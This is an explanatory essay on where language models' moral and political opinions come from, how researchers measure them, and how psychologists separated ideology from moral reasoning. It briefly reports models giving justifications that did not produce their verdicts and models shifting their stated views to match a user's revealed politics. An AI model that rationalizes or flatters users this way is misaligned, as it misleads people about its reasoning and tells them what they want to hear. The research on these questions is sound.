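# Where a language model's moral opinions come from: training data or reasoning

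## What does it mean for an opinion to come from training data or from reasoning?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People now ask these chatbots moral questions, and the models often reply with a definite position and several reasons for it. A model may have picked up that position from its training text or worked it out while answering, and it is difficult to tell which.

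The example is assisted dying, the practice of helping a patient to end their own life. According to BMJ Group, the medical publisher, Belgium has allowed it since 2002 and Canada since 2016, while Italy still forbids it. Doctors also disagree about it. *It is difficult to be absolutely sure one way or the other* analyses a 2020 survey of Finnish physicians, in which 9% of respondents fully agreed that accepting euthanasia would benefit the relationship between physician and patient, and 19% fully agreed that it would harm the relationship. Only about a quarter of those invited replied.

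Language models sometimes disagree much less. In *MillStone*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) asked five models about 107 contested American issues, using six neutral wordings of each question and asking each wording fifteen times. On 26 issues, the models' shares of "pro" answers were within ten percentage points of each other, though on 12 others the two models furthest apart differed by more than 80 points. Some of the agreement may reflect a general lean towards "pro", since all five models favoured that side on most issues, from 58% of issues for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 79% for the smallest Llama model. On assisted dying itself, the AI vendor Opper made six newer models vote yes or no for its page *Is assisted suicide ethical?*, and all six voted yes. GPT-5.4, for instance, called the practice ethically defensible for competent adults in unbearable and irreversible suffering, appealed to autonomy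 and compassion, and treated the danger of coercion as a reason for safeguards rather than a ban. One forced vote per model measures very little, but GPT-5.4's answer is typical of the moral opinions whose origin needs explaining.

### How a model comes to have an answer

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model reads an enormous amount of text, including web pages, books and computer code, and predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If it is given the opening of an essay for or against assisted dying, it will continue arguing for the same side.

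Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on example prompts paired with the desired answers, and the model learns to reply as an assistant would. In preference optimization, people or another model rank several answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers like the higher-ranked ones more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a checking program or another model scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The last two methods overlap because developers often use reinforcement learning for preference optimization, with scores from a separate model trained on the rankings.

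An opinion can enter at any of these points. A model might pick up a view on assisted dying from essays about it, or from the preferences of the people ranking answers, even if none of those people meant to teach one. Triedman and Shmatikov cite David Rozado's finding that base models are politically fairly neutral and fine-tuned ones lean left, which would make the later stages important. "Training data" therefore has to cover all the material that shaped the weights: the pretraining text, the example answers, the rankings and the scores.

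After training, a model's weights stay fixed while it answers, but the amount it writes before giving an answer can vary. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer, and many recent models have a thinking mode that turns this on or off. The trace can affect the answer because the model produces one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If the trace contains the sentence "the patient is competent and has asked repeatedly", that sentence can influence the verdict much as it would if the user had typed it.

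### Three explanations of the same "yes"

If the training text contains far more writing in favour of assisted dying than against it, or if the people ranking answers preferred the sympathetic ones, the model may have learned its verdict directly, the way it learns the name of a capital city. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* cites work by Schramowski and colleagues, who found that language models contain human-like moral biases that reflect existing social norms. This makes direct learning plausible in general, though it doesn't settle where the model's opinion on any one question came from. If the model did learn a verdict this way, the verdict should follow the balance of opinion in the training material on that topic, and should change if someone removes or reverses that material. Reasoning before answering should make little difference, and the verdict should not carry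 over reliably to cases that nobody has written about.

Direct absorption does not require copying. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) matched phrases in the answers of OLMo-2-32B, a model with open training data, to its training text. The matches were sparse, which is evidence against the model reproducing its later-stage training data. But the model could still have taken its verdict from thousands of documents without repeating a line of any of them.

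On a second view, the model absorbed a principle, for example that competent adults may decide what happens to their own bodies, and it reaches its verdict on assisted dying by applying that principle. *Position* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes this from matching what people think. One task is to predict $P(j \mid q, \pi)$, the distribution of judgments $j$ that a population $\pi$ would give on a moral question $q$. The other is to take $q$ and a moral theory $T$ and produce a judgment $j$ with a justification $r$, which must validly derive $j$ from the principles of $T$ and the morally relevant features of $q$. A model could succeed at either task and fail at the other. It could match opinion polls on assisted dying without having one valid argument, or it could argue validly from an absolute ban on killing to a conclusion that most of the polled population rejects.

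If the model is applying a principle, its answer should depend only on the facts that the principle makes relevant. The answer should change if the patient is confused instead of competent, but not if the request moves from a Monday to a Tuesday. The philosopher Joshua May gives a similar example in an article by UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service: planning a surprise party can excuse lying to one's spouse, whatever day of the week it is. Deleting every document on assisted dying from the training data should also leave the verdict more or less intact, provided the model could learn the principle elsewhere, say from writing about patients who refuse treatment. Deleting that other writing should weaken the verdict. New cases are the most useful test, because the training data already contains the standard ones along with commentary on them. May and his co-authors, some of them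 at Google DeepMind, therefore want questions that no model has encountered, and offer one in which artificial insemination turns a father into his own half-brother.

A model's concern for suffering would not show that it applies a principle, let alone which one. Kierans and colleagues point out that a utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone affected, while a Kantian refuses to use a person as a mere means, whatever the total. Both care about harm, but they can reach opposite conclusions about the same case.

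The remaining explanation is rationalization, in which the stance comes first and the stated reasons did not produce it. If so, editing or deleting the reasoning trace should leave the answer unchanged, and the reasons should sometimes fail to support the answer. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) reports such mismatches between stated reasoning and stated verdict, and *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that some models attach sophisticated justifications to much less sophisticated choices. The latter paper suggests that post-training may teach the vocabulary of mature moral thought without the development that normally lies behind it in people, and proposes calling this "moral ventriloquism".

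Rationalization is compatible with direct absorption, since a model may absorb a verdict from its training data and then attach reasons to it. On either account, switching off the reasoning trace should change little. The wording of an answer will not show how the model reached its verdict. All six answers that Opper collected appeal to bodily autonomy, the relief of suffering and strict safeguards. A model could write this if it were applying a principle of autonomy, repeating the most common defence of assisted dying, or looking for respectable support for a verdict already fixed. In a roadmap for testing the moral competence of language models, Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes as the difficulty of assessing whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its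 training data.

### Why accuracy cannot decide it

In arithmetic, researchers can distinguish reasoning from recall by testing a model on new problems. If the model correctly multiplies two long numbers that never appear together in its training text, it must have computed something, and its score on such problems is evidence of how well it computes. This method requires an answer key, which contested moral questions don't have.

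Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that, under reasonable pluralism, people can reasonably disagree about a moral question, so there is often no single correct answer to score a model against. Yet of the 69 papers they survey, 52 compare a model's judgments with a reference standard, such as crowd workers' votes or expert opinion, and only 10 ask whether a judgment falls within the range of acceptable ones. Agreement with a crowd shows that a model can predict the crowd's judgments, but a model that absorbed those judgments directly from its training data would agree as much as one that reasoned its way to them, and perhaps more.

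One response is to grade the model's argument instead of its verdict. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) do this using five criteria: whether the model identifies the morally relevant features of a case, how it weights them, what reasons it attaches to them, whether it combines them into a coherent judgment, and whether it identifies missing information. This measures quality better than checking whether the model reaches a given verdict. However, Kierans and colleagues note that researchers have no shared record of what even a single moral theory implies across many cases, so each benchmark uses its own standard. A good argument can also be a rationalization. To test whether the argument caused the answer, researchers need to intervene by changing something and checking whether the answer changes.

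### A definition that allows for both

Data and reasoning are not cleanly separate sources of a model's opinions. A model learns how to reason from its training, including any reinforcement learning that rewarded reasoning traces ending in good answers. It also learns the premises it reasons from. If a trace starts by appealing to respect for autonomy, something in the data made that start likely. In a sense, everything a model writes comes from data and the prompt, so anyone who asks whether an opinion came from data or reasoning, as if it must be only one, will always get the answer "data".

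The question becomes useful when it is about what an opinion depends on. An opinion depends on training data to the extent that changing the data changes the opinion while the reasoning setting stays fixed, and on reasoning to the extent that changing the reasoning changes the opinion while the weights stay fixed. An opinion can depend on both, or show no dependence on either across the changes tested.

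For this the stance has to be a number. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, supply a suitable one. One of their scenarios has a terminally ill mother, in constant pain, asking her child to help her die, and the model must choose between assisting and refusing. For a scenario $x$ and an action $a$, they define

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(z)\, p(a \mid z(x)),$$

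where $z(x)$ is one wording of the question and $p(z)$ is the weight of that wording. In practice they sample repeatedly from the model under six question forms, count how often it picks each action, and average the six results. The equal weights are a choice by the researchers, since nobody knows the natural mix of ways in which users ask. Averaging over wordings would be sensible for people too. In the survey experiment *Attitudes towards assisted dying are influenced by question wording and order*, mean support for assisted dying in chronic disease was 2.84 when the question named a concept and 3.67 when it described a context.

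An invented example illustrates the definition. Two copies of a model are identical except that the first learned from corpus A and the second from corpus B. A researcher asks each copy many times whether it agrees that assisted dying should be legal, first with thinking mode off and then with it on. The table gives the probability that each copy answers "agree" in each mode.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Effect of reasoning |
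|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus A | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| Corpus B | 0.30 | 0.65 | +0.35 |
| Effect of data (A minus B) | +0.30 | +0.05 | |

The opinion depends on both, and the size of each effect depends on the other. The choice of corpus matters a good deal when the model answers at once and hardly at all when it reasons first. The table is consistent with either of two explanations. Corpus B may contain more opposition to assisted dying but just as much general writing in favour of personal autonomy, which the model draws on when it reasons. Or the two copies may share a post-training stage that rewarded reasoning traces ending in liberal conclusions.

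How much of an opinion is attributed to data and how much to reasoning can depend on which is changed first. Going from corpus B without reasoning to corpus A with reasoning raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.70, a total change of 0.40. Changing the data first raises it to 0.60, and adding reasoning then raises it to 0.70, so 0.30 of the change is attributed to data and 0.10 to reasoning. Adding reasoning first raises it to 0.65, and changing the data then raises it to 0.70, so 0.35 is attributed to reasoning and 0.05 to data. The share attributed to data is therefore three-quarters in the first order and one-eighth in the second.

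The two orders give different splits because the causes interact. Reasoning has an effect 0.25 smaller under corpus A than under corpus B. Without this interaction, both orders would give the same split. A common compromise, called the Shapley value in game theory, is to average over the orders. That gives $(0.30 + 0.05)/2 = 0.175$ to data and $(0.10 + 0.35)/2 = 0.225$ to reasoning. The two shares add up to 0.40 because averaging divides the interaction equally between the causes, but nothing in the model's behaviour requires an equal division.

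An opinion's dependence on data or reasoning is always relative to a particular change, and swapping ten documents is a very different test from swapping half a corpus. Even when the reasoning setting is fixed, a model with different weights will write different traces, so the 0.05 in the right-hand column includes any effect the data had through the trace. With thinking mode off, the model still passes its input through many layers of computation before it produces a token, and it could apply a principle there without writing it down. A small effect from switching thinking mode off would therefore show that the written trace mattered little, but not whether the model had absorbed a verdict or a principle. The four probabilities in the table do not depend on the order of the changes, so researchers who can measure all four should report them alongside whatever split they prefer.

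## What opinions do models express, and how stable are they?

Each of those four probabilities depends on how the model is questioned and how its replies are scored, and different procedures can give quite different results. Opper's forced vote on assisted dying produced six yeses out of six. But *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), a study of moral values in Chinese and American models, reports that Scherrer and colleagues had earlier found models confident that drivers should avoid pedestrians but uncertain about assisted suicide. Opper used newer models and a different question, so these two results can't show whether models have changed their position.

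A single "yes" also reveals little about a model's stance (the position it expresses on a question), because the model might say yes 95% of the time or only 55% of the time.

### How researchers measure a stance

The simplest method is to ask the model multiple-choice questions from opinion polls. The researcher either samples its answer many times or reads off the probability of each option. In 2023 Santurkar and colleagues did this with OpinionQA, a set of questions from American surveys. They compared the models' answers with the public's using the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn one distribution into the other. On their scale, 1 is a perfect match. *AI political opinions differ from most Americans* reports that OpenAI's davinci model scored 0.791 against the whole population, while even the least typical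 demographic group scored 0.865. Those models are obsolete, but researchers still use the method.

Political orientation tests combine answers into a position. The best known, the Political Compass Test, has 62 propositions, each with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It produces an economic coordinate (left to right) and a social one (libertarian to authoritarian). The test's makers do not publish the scoring formula. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed it by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website. They found that only 18 propositions affect the economic coordinate, while 43 affect the social one. On a scale from −10 to +10, changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average and the social score by 0.47. A model's economic position therefore depends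 on a few heavily weighted propositions.

A score near the centre is also ambiguous. If researchers shuffle the answer options, as Debevc and colleagues did, a model that guesses at random or always picks the first option will average (0, 0), the same score as a model with moderate opinions. They suspect this explains some of the smallest models' near-centre scores.

Voting-advice applications are similar, but their questions are about current policy proposals, and they match the user's answers to those of parties or politicians. They are popular before elections in countries with many parties, such as Sweden and Switzerland.

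People rarely give chatbots a list of options, so other researchers let the model write freely and have a judge, usually another language model, classify the text. The largest recent example is *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), by a team led by Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The team combined 107 Swedish policy propositions with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and opinion pieces, and three framings (neutral, positive and negative). They gave each of six models all 24,717 prompts, which produced 148,302 responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each response as only pro, mostly pro, neutral, mostly con, only con or a refusal. The researchers converted the five stance labels to scores from +2 to −2 and averaged them for each model and issue, leaving out refusals.

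On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, for instance, the neutral prompts led Grok 4.3 to write 11 texts that were only pro, 1 mostly pro, 25 neutral, 17 mostly con and 20 only con, and to refuse three times. Its score was

$$\frac{2(11) + 1 - 17 - 2(20)}{74} = -0.46.$$

Grok wrote one-sided texts in both directions, so its average looks like mild opposition. The full set of counts is more informative than the average.

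The method also depends on the model that labels the answers. Bruinsma and colleagues have prepared 540 responses for human coders to check against Gemini's labels, but have not finished the comparison. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used three judge models to classify answers as liberal, conservative or neutral. Their average agreement was κ = 0.38, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When judges agree this little, small differences between the models they rate deserve little weight.

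### Placing models among politicians and voters

None of these methods says how far left a left-leaning answer is. Political scientists have a standard way of dealing with this for legislators and judges, which is to estimate each person's position, or ideal point, from the pattern of their votes. In a common version, the probability that person $i$ votes yes on item $j$ is

$$P(\text{yes}_{ij}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}},$$

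where $\theta_i$ is the person's position, $b_j$ is the position at which yes and no are equally likely, and $a_j$ is how sharply the item divides people. If $a_j$ is positive, people further to the right are more likely to vote yes; if it is negative, people further to the left are. For a bill with $a = 2$ and $b = 0$, a legislator at +1 votes yes with probability 0.88, one at 0 with probability 0.50, and one at −1 with probability 0.12.

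An algorithm searches for the voter positions and item values that best explain all the votes together. The researcher chooses which end of the scale is conservative, but doesn't need to decide in advance which bills are. Researchers can then add a language model as another voter, provided they have its votes on the same items.

Aldahoul and colleagues did this with 43 models. They told each model to play a member of the House of Representatives voting on 1,221 bills and resolutions, a Supreme Court justice deciding 1,749 cases, and a voter answering 46 questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans. They used a one-dimensional statistical model of the kind described above for the justices and a related two-dimensional one for Congress. They used principal component analysis for the voters, which finds the weighted combination of answers that accounts for the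 most variation between people (32% in this case).

Compared with legislators, the models covered most of the range between the two parties on the main partisan dimension, but were liberal on a second dimension that political scientists usually associate with civil rights. Every model was to the left of the justices John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, both moderate conservatives. Among voters, every model was on the Democratic side, and the most liberal ones were well to the left of the average strong Democrat.

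The models' ideological ranking also changed between the bill votes and the voter survey. GLM 5 Turbo was one of the most conservative models when voting on bills and one of the most liberal in the survey. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the most conservative in the survey, but still only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat. A ranking of models by ideology therefore applies only to the bills or survey questions used to produce it.

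One reason is that it's often unclear from the text of a bill or court case which side is liberal. Aldahoul and colleagues coded each answer as +1 or −1 according to political side and used the variance to measure consistency. The variance is $4p(1-p)$ if a share $p$ of the answers fall on one side. On the voter survey the models' mean variance was 0.60, which corresponds to an 82–18 split and is about the same as for strong partisans (0.61). On court cases their median variance was 0.99, which corresponds to a 55–45 split. A model that sides with each camp about half the time will look moderate, but this is weak evidence that it has moderate views.

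The averages also hide differences between issues. Of all the positions that models took on individual issues in the voter survey, about half were to the left of the average strong Democrat and about 3% were to the right of the average strong Republican. The positions on the left were concentrated in healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare. On gun control, immigration and taxes, most models fell between the two groups. Mistral Large combined liberal positions on abortion and immigration with a strongly conservative one on policing.

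### Recent findings on political lean

In June 2026 the Washington Post asked the models behind six chatbots political questions and classified the arguments in their answers. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% and both sides in the other 57%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% and never gave only right-leaning arguments. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but still gave more answers that were exclusively left-leaning. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments in 50% of its answers, twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

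AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* adds that the Post limited answers to 30 words. That leaves little room to present a second side, although Gemini nearly always did. The Decoder also doubts that "left" and "right" are adequate labels, since the right-leaning position on some topics conflicts with scientific consensus.

Aldahoul and colleagues used more natural questions and got much milder results. They took 1,019 real political conversations with ChatGPT, put the users' questions to five other models, and kept the 883 cases for which all three judges returned valid classifications. A majority of judges rated most answers from every model as neutral. Among the answers that leaned, liberal ones outnumbered conservative ones for every model.

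The table shows these two tests alongside the neutrally framed prompts of Bruinsma and colleagues. Each company's models differ between columns, so the table can compare product lines at most.

| Developer | Only left-leaning arguments, Washington Post test (The Decoder) | Liberal / conservative / neutral answers to real users' questions (Aldahoul and colleagues) | Swedish issues, out of 107, with at least half the texts neutral (Bruinsma and colleagues) |
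|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | 12.8% / 6.5% / 80.8% | 77 |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 16.6% / 4.1% / 79.4% | 11 |
| Anthropic | 43% | 17.6% / 2.8% / 79.6% | 31 |
| xAI | 40% | 20.4% / 13.4% / 66.2% | 9 |
| Google | 7% | not tested | 43 |
| Mistral | not tested | 29.6% / 6.0% / 64.4% | 22 |

OpenAI's models were the most one-sided in the first test and the most neutral in the other two. Differences between model versions may explain part of this, since the results in the middle column come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But the Swedish study used an OpenAI model from May 2026, which wrote balanced texts on most issues when it had about a thousand tokens to write them.

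The Swedish results on party politics are harder to interpret. The Social Democrats were numerically the closest party to all six models, but no difference in distance between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's press release *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes every model except Grok as close to the centre of Swedish politics. The distance measure only weakly supports this. Party positions in the data are always ±1 or ±2, so a model that scored zero on every issue would be closest to whichever party gave the mildest answers.

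The prompts may also have pushed the models towards agreement. The paper's example of a neutral prompt asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already favours one side. No model produced mostly negative texts on a majority of tasks for any neutrally framed issue. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, though the two proposals point in opposite political directions. Comparisons between models are more reliable than any one model's score, because all six received the same prompts. Grok scored −0.46 and +1.92 on these proposals, making it more conservative than the others on both. It was also harsher on deportation and on prison sentences for young offenders.

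According to the investor Tunguz, The Economist compared 25 models with national populations by giving them the World Values Survey, a questionnaire on moral beliefs that researchers have used in about 100 countries since 1981. The survey places people on one axis from traditional to secular values and on another from survival to self-expression. Most of the models were in the secular, self-expressive corner of The Economist's chart, far from most national populations, though Tunguz was surprised by how far apart the models were from one another. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* cites earlier studies that also found that GPT models answer moral and values questionnaires more like people in Western countries than like people elsewhere.

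Together, these findings are good evidence that most current models lean left or liberal when pressed to take a position on American researchers' questions. There is much weaker evidence that they lean this way when they are allowed to decline to choose. Grok is a partial exception.

### How far the answers move

A measured position can vary for two reasons, which Debevc and colleagues separate with a standard identity. If $C$ is a model's score and $s$ is one particular way of setting up the prompt, then

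$$\mathrm{Var}[C] = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{Var}(C \mid s)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_s\big(\mathbb{E}[C \mid s]\big).$$

The first term is the average variation in the model's answers to a fixed prompt. The second is the variation in its average answer as the prompt changes. Many studies set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, to zero. This nearly eliminates the first term, so the answers look very stable, but it doesn't reduce the second.

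When Aldahoul and colleagues repeated a prompt unchanged, the median agreement between a model's answers was above 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. When they reworded the instruction to pretend to be a voter, or removed it, average agreement with the original answers fell to about 0.7. They regard this as evidence that the wording of the instruction hardly matters. The result does support their finding of an overall lean, but agreement of 0.7 also means that a fair number of individual answers changed, which matters to anyone interested in a model's view on one question.

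Such doubts go back at least to 2024, when Röttger and colleagues compared the Political Compass Test to a spinning arrow because the results changed so much with the prompt. Debevc and colleagues have since run the test in 300 configurations on each of eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. Most models' average scores fell in the libertarian-left quadrant, but the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected the scores.

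The largest discrepancy between instruments comes from Switzerland. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss voting-advice application, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. He also had nine leading models vote yes or no on 48 federal referendums, using the government's official booklets. He correlated each party's position on the left-right scale with how often a model agreed with it. A correlation of −1 would mean that agreement fell steadily from the left-most party to the right-most.

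For the eight models he could compare on both, the mean correlation was −0.77 on Smartvote and +0.34 on the referendums. Agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 percentage points and with the Greens by 33, but with the centre-right FDP by only 6. On the referendums, most models agreed most closely with the centrist party Die Mitte or the FDP. A model's Smartvote position did not predict its referendum votes ($\rho = -0.25$, $p = 0.55$), although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

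Barmettler concludes that models are progressive about abstract statements and centrist about concrete decisions, but there are other possible explanations for the results. He acknowledges that some of the drop in agreement comes from replacing four answer options with two. The models may also have memorized the results, since the prompts gave the title and date of votes held between March 2021 and March 2026. GPT-5.4 matched the outcome of 97.9% of the referendums and 92.3% of the close ones. A model that reproduced memorized results would look centrist to the extent that Swiss majorities side with the centre. Grok and Mistral instead voted no on 94% and 83% of the referendums, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. Testing models on a few dozen invented referendums would help to separate these explanations.

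The wording of a question can change the opinion a model expresses. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The questions covered ten topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. On a five-point scale, the average difference between answers to the two versions was 0.74 points, in the direction the terms suggested. Changing the terms reversed a model's position in 16.9% of pairs for models with public weights and in 4.2% for closed commercial models.

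The same researchers also built political assumptions into questions, for example by mentioning either pressure on public services or economic growth before asking about immigration. The difference here was 1.14 points, but the 0.74-point difference is better evidence that wording alone can change a stance. In the multiple-choice version, the models rated opposing statements, so a model biased towards agreeing with any statement would appear to have changed sides. A model may also have accepted both claims, since immigration can strain services and raise growth.

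**Language.** Barmettler's referendum booklets have the same official content in German, French, Italian and Romansh. Consistency across the four languages ranged from 98% for GPT-5.4 to 50% for Mistral. Language can also determine whether a model answers at all. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites a study in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English. Debevc and colleagues, who tested 14 languages, think the differences they found are measurement drift rather than a distinct political outlook in each language.

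The answer format can affect what opinions a study reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides of the argument in nearly all of its answers to the Washington Post. When Barmettler asked it for a bare yes or no in German, it refused 98% of the time, and he had to leave it out of the referendum comparison. Gemini avoided taking a side in both cases, but a study that discarded refusals would have reported a position based on the 2% of questions Gemini answered. Debevc and colleagues also found that having a model discuss a proposition in free text before choosing an option changed its coordinates.

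The opinions a model expresses can depend on the user's politics and the model's version. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations in which a scripted user revealed a political identity through small talk and then asked about one of five topics. On abortion, GPT moved towards every user's view, Gemma refused to answer anyone, and Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost nobody else. A model that mirrors its users could have a moderate average without ever giving a moderate answer. The pattern can also change between releases. Grok 3 accommodated liberal users on abortion, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservative ones. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* found little change in the politics of seven chatbots, with Grok the one clear exception.

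### What "the model holds this opinion" has to specify

These results make a bare claim such as "Claude supports assisted dying" too vague to test. What researchers measure is

$$P(s \mid M, q, c),$$

where $s$ is support, opposition, neutrality or refusal, $M$ is an exact version of a model, $q$ is the proposition, and $c$ is everything else about the setting. The setting includes the wording, the language, the permitted answers and their length, any role the model has to play, and what it knows about the user. A claim about an opinion has to state all of these and say how the result varied across settings.

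An adequate claim about a model's opinion on assisted dying might be that a named version of the model supported legalization for terminally ill adults in 80% of replies, and in at least 65% for every wording. The claim would also include the test conditions, such as 50 samples for each of 20 wordings in English and French, with neutral answers allowed and no information about the user. Calling a model "left-leaning" also requires specifying the population or set of parties that defines the centre.

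We can reasonably say that a model *holds* an opinion if its majority answer stays the same under changes that have no bearing on the question. Deciding which changes are irrelevant takes judgement. Translating a question about whether assisted dying should be legal shouldn't change the answer, but adding evidence about coercion reasonably could.

The same requirement applies to any test of where an opinion came from. In the invented example of the two corpora, reasoning raised the first copy's probability of agreeing by 0.10. If a researcher also changed the wording when switching on thinking mode, the wording alone could produce a difference of that size. The setting therefore has to stay fixed within each comparison, and researchers need to repeat the comparison in several settings to find out whether the effect of data or reasoning is stable.

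## How have psychologists separated ideology from moral reasoning in people?

A person who thinks assisted dying should be legal may have thought the question through, or may have adopted the view from a church, a party or a family. Psychologists can't raise the same person twice under different influences, so they have measured ideology and moral reasoning separately. Ideology here means a shared set of political or religious positions, and moral reasoning means the way a person decides which considerations matter. Psychologists then used statistics to estimate how much each measure adds to a prediction of people's opinions. This work began long before language models existed, and researchers have since given some of the tests to models.

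### Kohlberg's levels of moral reasoning

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg told people short stories that ended in a dilemma and interviewed them about what the main character should do. In the best-known story, a man named Heinz has to decide whether to steal a drug for his wife, who is dying of cancer, after failing to get it by other means. Kohlberg was more interested in people's reasons than in their verdicts.

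He sorted the reasons into six stages on three levels. At the preconventional level, people think about punishment (stage 1) or what they stand to gain (stage 2). They might say, for example, that Heinz shouldn't steal because he could go to prison. At the conventional level, they think about being a good husband, friend or neighbour (stage 3), or about keeping the law and the social order (stage 4). At the postconventional level, they ask whether the law itself is justified, and appeal to rights and agreements that everyone could accept (stage 5) or to universal principles of justice (stage 6). People at the same stage can reach different verdicts. Someone at stage 4 could say that theft undermines the law, or that a husband's role gives him a duty to save his wife.

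Kohlberg believed that people everywhere move through these stages in the same order, without skipping any, and that later stages are morally better. For stage 6, he borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls, who defined justice by the principles people would choose if they didn't know what position they would hold in society. Critics objected that this tied a supposedly universal scale to one liberal philosopher.

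The interviews also rarely turned up any postconventional reasoning, in any country. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, suggest that people can't observe how they reach a moral judgment and find it hard to produce a justification from scratch. They also point out that Kohlberg's interviewees sounded like Rawls, while those of Carol Gilligan, who had criticized Kohlberg's theory as sexist, sounded like feminists, so the worry about rationalization applies to people too.

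### The Defining Issues Test

In James Rest's Defining Issues Test (DIT), first published in 1974, respondents read six dilemmas, including the story of Heinz and one about a doctor whose dying patient is in pain and asks for medicine that may be fatal. After each dilemma, respondents rate the importance of 12 considerations and rank the four most important, without having to explain their answers.

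*DIT2* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) includes a sample story from the revised test, in which a father thinks about stealing food for his starving family from a rich man who is hoarding it. The considerations listed with the story include whether people should uphold the community's laws, whether it is natural for a loving father to steal, and which values will be the basis for social cooperation. They are short questions that don't argue for either side, so the respondent has to supply the rest of the argument. Rest theorized that people recognize a question as important if they already have the way of thinking it belongs to, and otherwise pass over it.

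Rest's team replaced Kohlberg's six stages with three schemas, or general ways of thinking. The personal interests schema covers stages 2 and 3, maintaining norms covers stage 4, and postconventional thinking covers stages 5 and 6. They also loosened the definition of postconventional thinking, requiring only that it appeal to an ideal for organizing society that people can share and debate. The libertarian Robert Nozick, the communitarian Michael Walzer and Rawls all qualify.

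The P score is the share of a respondent's ranking points that go to postconventional considerations. A first choice earns 4 points, a second 3, a third 2 and a fourth 1, which makes 10 points per dilemma and 60 in all:

$$P = \frac{100}{60}\sum_{d=1}^{6}\sum_{r=1}^{4}(5-r)\,x_{dr},$$

where $x_{dr}$ is 1 if the respondent's choice number $r$ in dilemma $d$ is postconventional and 0 if it isn't. Someone whose first and third choices in the Heinz story are postconventional earns 4 + 2 = 6 points there. If the total over all six stories is 25 points, the P score is 41.7. Whether the respondent thinks Heinz should steal the drug has no effect on the score.

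Respondents could get a high score by picking whatever sounds lofty, so the test includes a few considerations that are grammatical but meaningless, such as whether the "epitome of eating" is reconcilable with the "culpability of stealing". Scorers discard the responses of anyone who ranks too many of these highly or whose rankings contradict their own ratings.

P scores rise with education. In the sample for *DIT2*, the average was 23.0 for ninth-graders, 28.7 for new college students, 33.7 for final-year students and 53.9 for students in graduate and professional schools. These groups were made up of different people tested at one point in time, but Rest's team also cites studies that followed the same people and found large gains over four years of college. They take the trend as evidence that the test measures development. However, more educated people also tend to be more liberal, so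 political views could explain the trend.

### The charge that the test measures politics

In 1983, the psychologist Nicholas Emler and two colleagues claimed that moral reasoning and political attitudes are "by and large one and the same thing" (quoted in Narvaez, Getz and colleagues, 1999, *Individual Moral Judgment and Cultural Ideologies*). Emler argued that adults who give most weight to law and order are conservatives and those who ask whether the law is just are radicals, and that neither group is more developed than the other. If that's right, the P score, which is meant to measure moral reasoning, actually measures political attitudes, and researchers who use it alongside a measure of politics are measuring the same thing twice.

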